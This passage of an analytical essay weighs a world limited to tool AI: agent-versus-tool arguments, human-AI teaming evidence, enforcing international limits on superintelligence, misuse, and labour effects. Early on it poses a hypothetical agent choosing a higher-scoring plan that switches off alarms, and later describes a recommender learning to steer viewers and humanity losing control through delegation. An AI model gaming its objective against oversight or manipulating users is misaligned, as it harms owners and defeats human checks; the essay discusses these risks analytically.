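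The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and developers have to find a good agent by training. Gwern therefore adds two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and enough time for the benefits of experimenting to outweigh the harm. In a hospital or a power station, one failed experiment could do more harm than the agent's benefits would ever offset.

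The proof also assumes that V measures what people care about. Suppose a tool can offer two plans, which score 5 and 7 on V and are worth that much to its owner. An agent can use either of these or a third plan, which scores 10 but is really worth −50 because it switches off the alarms. The agent picks the third plan and gets a higher score, as the proof requires, but its owner is much worse off. A person who had to approve that plan might have noticed that it switched off the alarms.

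The proof shows that a rule against acting can't raise the best achievable score and may lower it. It doesn't follow that people should leave the process, because an agent can ask a person for a decision, and the best possible agent might do so often.

### Barak's forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks both sides tie intelligence too closely to agency. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (Barak, 2023), he points out that he is much weaker than a champion weightlifter but could lift more than her with a forklift. The strength comes from the driver and machine together, and the forklift has no goals. A language model that can continue any text could likewise supply intelligence to a person, or to a thin layer of software that turns the model into an agent.

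Barak estimated that predicting text took 99.9% of the computing used to build models such as GPT-3.5. Training a large model takes an enormous number of small adjustments, too many to wait for a real-world result before each one. He accepted that companies would build useful agents. He expected many competing agents to draw on the same kind of non-agentic model, which makes a single dominant AI less likely but doesn't necessarily make the world safer.

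The 99.9% figure is now out of date. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* dates the era of scaling up training on prediction to 2018–2023. Developers then shifted towards reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from training done after the prediction stage.

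Cursor, which makes coding software, says that additional training and RL account for 85% of the computing used to build its Composer 2.5 model. Some of that additional training may be prediction, so RL's share could be much lower. Still, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* notes that RL lets models do tasks they could not do before, however much computing they spent on an answer.

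Barak's broader point is better supported than his number. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush found that a model better at prediction also performed better after RL. Gwern, too, considers RL a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. The strongest models now seem to get most of their knowledge from prediction and much of their skill at long tasks from practice.

A developer could train a model by trial and error on mathematics problems or simulated computers and still sell it as a tool that only gives advice. But this training makes the model good at finishing tasks, so the developer would be holding back an ability that customers want.

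### What happened in chess

Few people have worked with software that outperforms them for as long as chess players have. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, describes a 1998 match in León, Spain, in which he and Veselin Topalov could each consult a computer. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. With computers they drew 3–3, because the software cancelled out Kasparov's advantage in calculating tactics.

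In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. A strong player with a fairly weak laptop could beat Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that the winners were two American amateurs rated 1685 and 1398, while grandmasters are usually rated above 2500. They used three computers to beat teams of grandmasters. Kasparov credits their skill at directing the machines and concludes that a good process can matter more than a strong player.

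The economist Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess as a model for the future of work, but the teams' advantage was less clear than the tournament suggested. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Regan used a later chess program to grade about 850 performances by freestyle teams from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by computers alone. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they played the program's preferred move, but they did slightly worse than the computers when ranked by the size of their mistakes.

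The advantage didn't last. Gwern dates the change to around 2007, when games were increasingly decided by the human partner's mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square.

People remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes a 2017 win with a move that at first seemed to lose a piece and that both people and computers had overlooked. After programs based on neural networks arrived, Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses.

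In another game from that final, Edwards planned further ahead than the computers did. He spent 37 moves getting his opponent to advance one pawn, but the next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed his opponent to claim a draw.

The next final had 126 draws and 10 wins, according to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025). All ten wins came about because one player died suddenly, and the ten opponents who received them shared the title.

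These players had stopped adding anything that affected the results, but with days to think, they probably weren't making their computers' chess worse. Perfect play may lead to a draw, so a small human contribution might not show in the scores. Chess is also unusual because both players can see everything that matters. A doctor may know that a patient never takes her pills, or a manager may have heard that a supplier is about to close, but an AI can't use either fact unless someone tells it.

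### What experiments have found

For other kinds of work, the best evidence comes from two large reviews by the same team. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They distinguish augmentation, where a person with AI does better than a person alone, from synergy, where the pair does better than either could alone. They measured both with Hedges' g, which is roughly:

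g = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

Pairs of a person and an AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person with AI would do better than about 74% of people without it. But the pairs scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than the better of the two working alone, so an employer who cared only about the measured results should usually have used just the person or just the AI, whichever was better.

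The result depended heavily on which was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. One research group tested both situations with the same design:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

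Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. The hotel figures fit this explanation. If people's errors and the AI's were independent, and people kept any answer they shared with the AI, the two would disagree on about 48% of reviews. To reach 69% accuracy overall, people would have had to choose the right answer in about 60% of those disagreements, whereas they would have been right in 69% of them by always siding with the AI.

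The type of task mattered too. Pairs did worse on decisions with a fixed set of options (−0.27) and seemed to do better when they created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19), although that gain could be due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after the AI gave its input, as most rules about human approval would require.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to review studies of generative AI. The agents find studies, read them and extract the numbers, and they repeat this as new studies appear. By 26 October the new review had covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in their earlier review. Human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the pairs fell 0.35 short of the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

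That looks worse than the earlier shortfall of 0.23, but the margins of error overlap, so it isn't clear that the problem has grown. The agents may also have made mistakes. The team itself checked only 30 papers at each stage, though results from a second AI from a different model family mostly matched those of the first. Since the review includes only peer-reviewed work, many of the experiments probably used models well behind the best of late 2026.

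Both reviews give some reason to hope that a better division of labour would help. In the 2026 data, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Only three experiments in the earlier review had assigned the parts in advance, too few to support a conclusion. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that these experiments may differ in other ways, so nobody yet knows whether dividing the task caused the improvement.

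So in a tool-only world, requiring human approval can reduce accuracy as well as slow decisions. But most of these experiments measured average performance on ordinary cases. Human approval might still be worthwhile if it prevented a rare disaster, and a study of hotel reviews can't show whether it would.

### Doctors with and without AI

Some of the most careful trials come from medicine. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 US doctors worked through difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual reference sources, and the other half had only those sources. The typical score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

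The doctors could use an AI that diagnosed better than they did, but they got almost no benefit from it. One likely reason is that the researchers wrote careful prompts when they tested the AI alone, while the doctors had to work out how to use it themselves. In a later trial by the same group, 92 doctors made treatment decisions. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without, roughly level with the AI alone.

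Doctors and AI can diagnose more accurately when they reach their answers separately. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models tend to make different mistakes.

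A majority vote is more accurate when the judges' errors are independent. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote between two possible answers is right 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 0.78). If they all make the same errors, the vote is right only 70% of the time. A doctor who sees the AI's answer first may stop being an independent judge. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends deciding when people and AI should give their opinions before they communicate, and when an experiment should settle a disagreement. Getting several independent opinions costs more, because a hospital has to pay several doctors to look at a case that one would normally handle.

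In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read every scan. In the MASAI trial, which enrolled more than 100,000 women, an AI system first scored each scan for risk, and most of the low-risk ones went to a single radiologist. This approach found 29% more cancers than standard screening, with 44% less reading. A person still looked at every scan, so the trial is good evidence that human review can continue with a much smaller workload, though the workload fell because fewer people checked the scans.

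### When people lose the skill

Human approval offers little protection if people can no longer do the job themselves. One warning comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after, 1,443 in all. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of about a fifth.

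Each of the doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If a few months with AI really reduced their unaided skill by that much, students who had always relied on AI might never develop the skill. But the study was not a randomised trial. The later patients may have had fewer growths to find, or the doctors may have been busier, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had recorded. The study also covered only 19 doctors, so other hospitals would need to repeat it.

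Gwern expects people to check a tool's answers less the more they use and trust it, even if they keep their skills. People in a tool-only world could be required to practise regularly without AI, as airlines require pilots to practise for emergencies. Patients might object to doctors practising on them without the more accurate tool, so much of the practice would probably have to take place in simulators.

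### How assistants became agents

Karnofsky expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI, because most software he knew of gave people information and let them act on it. Yudkowsky replied that people notice this kind of software because they deal with it directly. Software waits for people's advice only where it is worth the delay, so a computer rearranges its memory and a car corrects a skid without anyone's permission.

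YouTube moved in this direction before chatbots did. Its recommendation system originally predicted which video a viewer would choose next, but engineers then used reinforcement learning to train it on the longer-term effects of its suggestions. In a 2019 talk that Gwern quotes, the lead researcher called this the largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and said it could "lead the users toward a different state". Viewers still had formal control of each click, but the software had learned to influence the sequence of videos they chose.

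The first general chatbots were much closer to Karnofsky's tools. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, answered questions and left the user to act. Within months, hobbyists had built AutoGPT, a program that fed a language model's output back into the model so that it could pursue a goal over many steps. AutoGPT often got stuck, but more capable models and reinforcement learning later made such systems reliable enough for the leading developers to sell.

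*Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reported in February that Scale AI, which supplies training data to DeepMind, Meta and Apple, has also shifted mostly to reinforcement learning, which helps models complete tasks. Cursor advertises Composer 2.5 as built for long-running agents.

Karnofsky was right that a very capable general AI could start out as a tool, as the leading ones did for a few years. Gwern and Yudkowsky were right that it wouldn't stay that way by default. Companies built agents as soon as the models were good enough, so a tool-only world would need rules against building agents and couldn't rely on customers preferring tools.

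Armstrong's version has less support, because engineers made this change deliberately and advertised it, so it didn't have to be hidden in a tool's plan. Market success also can't show that agents serve their users better in the long run, because a company can profit from an agent whose worst failures harm someone else.

### Research that would keep people useful

People may add so little to capable AI partly because developers have rarely tried to build AI that works well with them. Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that too much research aims to replace workers and too little to augment them. They blame commercial incentives and the culture of computer science, and say the technology doesn't have to develop this way. They don't oppose all automation. They also report that a small but growing number of businesses have changed their minds after disappointing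 attempts to automate.

One proposal is the "white box" agent, which shows its sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as it works, so a person can step in partway through. Most current systems are hard to follow like this because they learned from finished work. A model trained on a thousand Renaissance paintings, but not on the sketches and revisions behind them, can produce a new painting without being able to explain how to make one.

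Programming is the exception because public code repositories record every change. Unger and Narayanan ask readers to imagine that coding agents had instead learned to produce finished programs in machine code, which people can hardly read. Programmers could then only accept or reject the result, and the agents would replace them instead of helping them. Law, medicine and many sciences have no comparable public record, so the proposal would require people to create one.

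Unger and Narayanan also want faster systems. Working with a slow agent is like working with a colleague who leaves the room for 20 minutes after every question, and people soon start handing over whole tasks instead. An agent that answered at once would be easier to work with, but it would also produce more for people to check.

This research programme has few results so far. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 review, but in the 2026 review people gained more from AI that gave them. Records of how people work are also what a company needs to automate a job, and Unger and Narayanan note that Meta is already studying its own employees for that purpose. The same data could train an agent that shows a lawyer each step of an argument or one that replaces the lawyer, and at present the replacement is easier to sell. A law that required human approval for important decisions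 would give companies a reason to build the agent that shows its steps.

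## Would a world that stopped short of superintelligence hold together?

Since companies build agents as soon as they can, governments would have to enforce any limit on AI. Even if every country able to build superintelligence agreed not to, each government would still have to consider whether another was building it in secret, and whether to build it first.

### When breaking the limit pays

A government comes out ahead by secretly breaking the limit if:

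(1 − q)G > qS + pL

Here q is the chance that other countries detect the project, G is the gain if they don't, and S is the loss from their sanctions if they do. The chance that the project ends in catastrophe is p, and L is the loss the catastrophe would bring to the country that caused it.

Suppose G is 100, S is 50, L is 1,000, and inspectors have an even chance of detecting the project. The expected gain is 50 and the expected loss from sanctions is 25. If a leader thinks the risk of catastrophe is 1%, the total expected loss rises by 10 to 35, which is still less than the gain, so the leader breaks the limit. If the leader thinks the risk is 10%, the total is 125, and the leader keeps to the limit.

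The chance of detection needed to deter a leader is (G − pL)/(G + S):

| Leader's estimate of p | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 1% | 60% |
| 5% | 33% |
| 10% | 0% |

Persuading leaders that the danger is real could therefore strengthen the limit as much as better inspection would. The size of L also matters. If a leader counted extinction as a loss of 10,000, a 1% risk would deter them even without inspectors.

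The formula leaves out what the other side is doing. A leader who expects a rival to build superintelligence anyway may think that any catastrophe would happen whether or not they cheat. In that case, p should include only the extra risk from the leader's own project, so suspicion alone can make cheating look worthwhile.

### Suicide race or entente

Tegmark and Amodei disagree about these quantities. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. In a suicide race, p is high and L is much larger than G, so a side that cheats should expect to lose more than it gains, even if nobody could detect the cheating.

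Amodei's entente strategy assumes that a careful developer can keep p low. It also makes G larger, because winning would prevent an authoritarian government from getting there first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. That is a fair point, but racing also affects how people build AI. Tegmark expects that if the West races, China is certain to race too, and both sides will cut corners on safety.

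The two positions have moved closer together. The entente strategy of 2024 called for "scaling quickly", but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) Amodei argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would support a pause only if it were verifiable and included China. Tegmark would let each country begin with its own safety standards.

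The stability of such a world depends largely on whether rivals could trust each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather stop if the other does too.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model both possibilities. Aguirre is one of the co-authors. Racing improves a country's chance of winning but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, and C is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe victory would be. For two equally matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, with moderate uncertainty about who would win, their formulas give three outcomes:

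- If C is below about 0.8, both countries race.
- If C is between 0.8 and 2.2, each stops if it trusts the other to stop.
- If C is above 2.2, each stops even if the other races.

Most people would consider extinction far more than 2.2 times as bad as victory is good, so racing seems irrational in the model if leaders accept the 15% figure. If a leader believed that racing gave the same advantage at a risk of only 1%, C would have to exceed 25 before stopping made sense, even if the rival had already stopped.

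Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and the 2023 Bletchley summit as signs that concern is growing. Most of that evidence is at least two years old, and much of it is about researchers and voters, not the leaders who would decide. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!". It also concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which leaves some room for an agreement.

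### An agreement with a clock

The usual remedy is an agreement that each side can verify. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China. Its members would restrict large training runs and dangerous AI research, track AI chips to check compliance, and leave people free to use current AI applications.

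Inspectors would not have to catch every cheat. In a worked example by Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint and 3.2 from a secret project that succeeds. If inspectors detect the project in time, the other side starts racing too, and the cheat gets only 1.0. Cheating stops paying once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%:

0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

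That would deter a government that did the calculation correctly, but one that went ahead anyway would still have a 68% chance of getting away with it.

Deterrence also gets harder with time. Gan assumes that both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, so their total computing power doubles every six months. At the start, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. Two years later, it would need less than six months. Inspectors have to work faster as that time shrinks, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either side. That is well short of the five-year pause that *AI 2040: Plan A* calls for.

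An agreement between equals would be harder still. If the trailing country had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and in Gan's example no agreement would work even at the start. Yet Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He wants the US to push China towards a mutual deal by threatening "throttling". The threat might get China to sign, but it wouldn't give inspectors more time.

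The 19 months depend on numbers Gan chose for illustration. The agreement would last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, and would never start if monitoring cost twice as much. In the example, being overtaken for a while also counts as a decisive defeat, even though in the same simulation a leader who ignored the cheating and resumed work on schedule after three years would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Limiting the number of new chips, as well as what people do with them, would directly delay the agreement's collapse.

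Governments are far from such an agreement. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, urged American and Chinese officials to use a September dialogue to discuss loss of control over AI and the speed of its development, but told readers not to expect a treaty.

### Tools that speed up AI research

Permitted tools could also shorten a secret project, because a coding agent that improves a hospital's database can also improve the software that trains the next model. Amodei notes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

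In the scenario behind Gan's example, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Research gets faster as the models improve, so the second half of that progress takes only about three months. The 18 months is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *Plan A*, and the three months follows from Gan's own assumptions about the size of that speedup. In Epoch AI's tests, models recovered little of a human research team's gain, which is a reason to doubt that AI can yet do AI research alone.

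A shorter project is harder to catch. If inspectors have a 5% chance of finding a secret project each month, they have a 71% chance of finding one that takes two years but only a 26% chance of finding one that takes six months. With the numbers used earlier, the longer project would not be worth the risk to a leader who thought the chance of catastrophe was 1%, while the shorter one would be worth it even to a leader who thought the chance was 5%.

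The proposed remedy is to restrict the research itself. The Pro-Human AI Declaration would ban AI designed to improve itself, and *Plan A* would allow training only in audited data centres. Inspectors would find it much harder to judge the purpose of research than to count chips. A method that reduces the computing needed to train a medical model may do the same for a general one. If such methods halved the computing needed each year, after five years a developer staying under Aguirre's cap of 10^27 operations could match a model that would once have taken 32 times as many. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would affect more of the tools people already relied on.

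Countries could instead use the same tools for safety research. In Gan's example, if both sides make a verified commitment to do more of this research, their agreement lasts more than 25 months rather than 19, because cooperation becomes more valuable.

### Misuse of permitted tools

Even if nobody broke the limit, people could do a lot of damage with the AI it allowed. In *Engineering the future*, Aguirre points out that someone who wants a new chemical weapon today has to find a team of chemists, pay them, and persuade them to do something plainly illegal. A capable AI without safeguards would provide the expertise and remove the need to persuade anyone.

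The clearest evidence so far comes from AI-assisted cyberattacks. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, citing Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they used familiar methods, and the centre said good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen.

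These events partly resemble a scenario in *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. AI progress seems to stall by late 2026, leaving useful but mostly narrow systems. In one ending, progress stays stalled, cybercrime rises, and large organisations defend themselves with AI. In the other, a last large training run produces reliable agents, and a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download. Researchers then remove its safeguards, hackers overwhelm small companies and local governments, and nobody can take the model back. The scenario is fiction, but it gives a reason to limit how well openly available systems can act on their own.

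Evidence about biology is harder to publish, because a convincing public demonstration could help an attacker. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) gives an example that did not involve AI. Researchers accidentally made mousepox far more lethal, and others later produced a version that killed even vaccinated mice. Some scientists worry that a similar change could make human smallpox as deadly.

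Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, fears that deeper science will eventually produce "recipes for ruin", simple instructions that a small group with ordinary skills could follow cheaply to do catastrophic damage. The atomic bomb shows how unexpected such a discovery can be. Someone who knew no nuclear physics would find it absurd that bringing together two inert pieces of metal, each light enough to carry, could destroy a city. A bomb still takes an industrial effort to build, but the next discovery might not require one.

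Nielsen's main concern is therefore how much power a technology gives people, whether or not they can control it. A perfectly obedient AI could be disastrous if it helped a doomsday cult. The same argument applies to biological tools that act only on instructions, because if they sped up the search for cures, they could also speed up the discovery of dangerous recipes.

Nielsen admits that this view rests largely on intuition, and that experts in other fields, including many economists, don't share it. He also says that, without superintelligence on the horizon, he would leave the problem to later generations, because people have coped surprisingly well with dangerous technology so far. If he is right, slower science would be one of the advantages of a tool-only world.

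Aguirre proposes restricting the release of powerful models, much as governments restrict details of nuclear weapons. He concedes that this only gains time, since software is easy to copy and any useful capability is likely to spread eventually. Society could use that time to build defences, as d/acc recommends. But Nielsen thinks some recipes might be almost impossible to defend against. The only protection would then be to avoid whole branches of science, and scientists would have to recognise the danger before they knew exactly what they would find.

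### Who controls the tools

Restricting powerful models means fewer people control them. Aguirre expects the ban on superintelligence to prevent the worst concentration of power, because whoever controlled such a system could replace whole organisations of people. But a few companies would still own the best tools, and governments could use those tools to stay in power. In CFG's "Big AI" scenario, AI agents still need human oversight, but a handful of firms become so important that in one ending even governments may be unable to challenge them.

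Enforcement could concentrate power further. If only audited data centres may train large models, the officials who license those centres decide which companies can compete. Open models would widen access, but Aguirre doubts that they would do much to spread power. Free operating systems have existed for decades, and Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate the market.

Aguirre proposes public and non-profit AI developers, along with public funds that would buy shares in AI companies and pay dividends to citizens. The weakness is that many of the people who would have to approve these changes benefit from the present arrangement. Public ownership can also move power from a company to a government without giving citizens any more of it.

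### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose influence even if nobody tried to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't work without human labour. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

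US workers have received about 60% of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. If AI did most of the work, less money would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. It could also replace soldiers and police officers with machines that, unlike people, can't refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

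"Rentier states" live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' taxes. The comparison with them is a useful warning, but not every country with oil follows the pattern. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a new source of income.

Kulveit and colleagues think that attempts to fix one system may weaken another. If the state supported people who had lost their jobs, for example, it would gain economic power over them just as they lost power over it. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends taxing the use of AI before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Norway's experience supports acting early. But the tax would also make governments more dependent on AI, the problem it is meant to solve.

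All of this requires AI that can replace people in most of their roles, but it doesn't require superintelligence. A world that banned only superintelligence would be fully exposed, because it could still build AGI. A tool-only world would be better protected, because companies and governments would still need people to direct the tools.

That protection could weaken over time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity can lose control through many small decisions to delegate, each sensible on its own. Kulveit and colleagues list human oversight and limits on AI's autonomy among their remedies, but expect these two to be mostly "stopgaps". The more a limit slows growth, the more companies gain by getting around it. If only some countries kept the limit, the strongest economies might be those whose citizens had the least influence.

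Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this account includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. It leaves out strikes, protests, political movements and people's dislike of being pushed aside, all of which have changed the course of earlier technologies. The unions and churches behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration are an early example of such resistance to AI. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that protest works because governments need people's cooperation, and that AI surveillance could stop unrest before it spread. Both could be right at different times. If so, resistance would have to succeed while employers and armies still needed people.

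### How tools could steady the world

The same tools could make the limit easier to keep. In Gan's example, cheaper monitoring made more difference than almost anything else, and AI could lower the cost by comparing chip sales, electricity use and satellite images with what each country had declared. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements, and much of that work would not need a system that acts on its own.

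Another approach is to build the checks into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that if the risk of catastrophe is at least 10% and the prize for winning is limited, a country would need odds of about three to one in its favour before cheating on an agreement enforced this way looked rational. The checks would have to resist tampering by governments with physical access to the chips, and they wouldn't cover older chips made without them.

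AI can also help defenders, who can repair a flaw once and send the repair to everyone. So far it has been much better at finding flaws than at getting them fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports that a review of Anthropic's public list counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the people who maintain the software. Many of these people are volunteers, so paying more of them might improve security faster than a better model would.

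Better institutions might help most with trust. Aguirre notes that countries often get stuck in situations that are bad for nearly everyone because none can risk moving first. AI could model each side's incentives, search for a deal that both prefer, and help each make commitments the other can check. He doesn't expect the market to produce such tools. Chinese and American officials would also have good reason to doubt a mediator trained in the other's country. The two governments might have to build one together, with each able to inspect the other's work.

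## How would people work, earn and govern themselves?

Some people would still lose their jobs to AI without superintelligence. In *Engineering the future*, Aguirre expects AI agents to take over far fewer whole jobs if nobody builds AGI, but still thinks "huge labor displacement" is probable over a period of years. Jobs can disappear even when a person stays in charge, because one person with good tools can do work that used to take several. The Swedish breast cancer trial, for example, kept human review but took much less of radiologists' time.

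Aguirre's economic case for a limit draws on modelling by Korinek and his collaborators. In their models, wages rise as machines take over parts of a job, because the worker gets more done, but collapse once machines can do nearly all of it. Aguirre wants to stop while wages are still rising, but occupations reach the turning point at different times. Translators may already be past it, while nurses are probably far from it.

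### Jobs that nobody advertised

The US has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth before the pandemic would predict, according to an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the policy group RAISE US (cited in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers reduced white-collar employment mostly by hiring fewer people rather than by laying people off.

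The 1.5 million figure depends on extending the 2005–19 trend, which gives 33.4 million white-collar jobs today instead of the actual 31.9 million. If growth would have slowed by about 0.7 percentage points a year after 2019 even without AI, the gap would disappear. The researchers say higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread loss of jobs in the payroll records of millions of US workers up to June 2026. But employment of people aged 22–25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The losses were concentrated where people mainly use AI to replace human tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly helps the worker.

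That last result is encouraging for a tool-only world, although the researchers do not claim to show cause and effect. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in US graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Employment in occupations exposed to AI could still have fallen, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop and so not be counted as unemployed.

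France has a similar pattern. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, October 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen most in the occupations where AI can do or assist with the most tasks. Total employment at companies that use AI heavily did not differ significantly from that at other companies.

Asking workers directly misses most of this, because nobody can report losing a job that an employer never advertised. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 Americans in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI and 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI.

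### AI that makes skill more valuable

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call for developers to build AI that raises the value of what workers know. They argue that pay depends on how scarce a skill is as well as how useful it is. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but controllers earn about three and a half times as much because their training takes years. A tool that made anyone a competent controller would make flying cheaper, but it would also reduce controllers' pay.

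They sort technologies by their effect on skill:

| Technology | Example | Effect on the value of workers' skill |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Uncertain, because faster work can lower prices |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| Automating | A robot installs the cable | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | A simple device lets a technician measure blood oxygen without a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for those who did the task before |
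| Task-creating | Fibre-optic networks need people to plan and maintain them | Rises |

In their view, only the last is clearly good for workers, so a tool that merely speeds up an existing task doesn't qualify. One of their imagined examples is a simulator that trains aircraft mechanics to repair spacecraft, a growing field with few experts to displace. Another is a classroom assistant that works out what each pupil has misunderstood and suggests how to group the class, which would let a teacher tailor lessons in ways that aren't practical now.

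Some AI tools already help people do their jobs. Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, has an assistant that analyzes photographs and sensor data and suggests repairs. Engineers reportedly write maintenance reports in half the time, but there is no data yet on how their wages changed. A Chinese delivery company gave couriers with hearing impairments a chatbot that converts speech to text and back. Their customer ratings had been lower than other couriers', but the gap closed after the chatbot was introduced.

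History gives some reason to hope that new kinds of work will appear. More than six in ten US workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940. But since 1980, much of the new work has gone to professionals and managers, while automation has mostly displaced factory and office staff. New work may therefore not help the people who are displaced.

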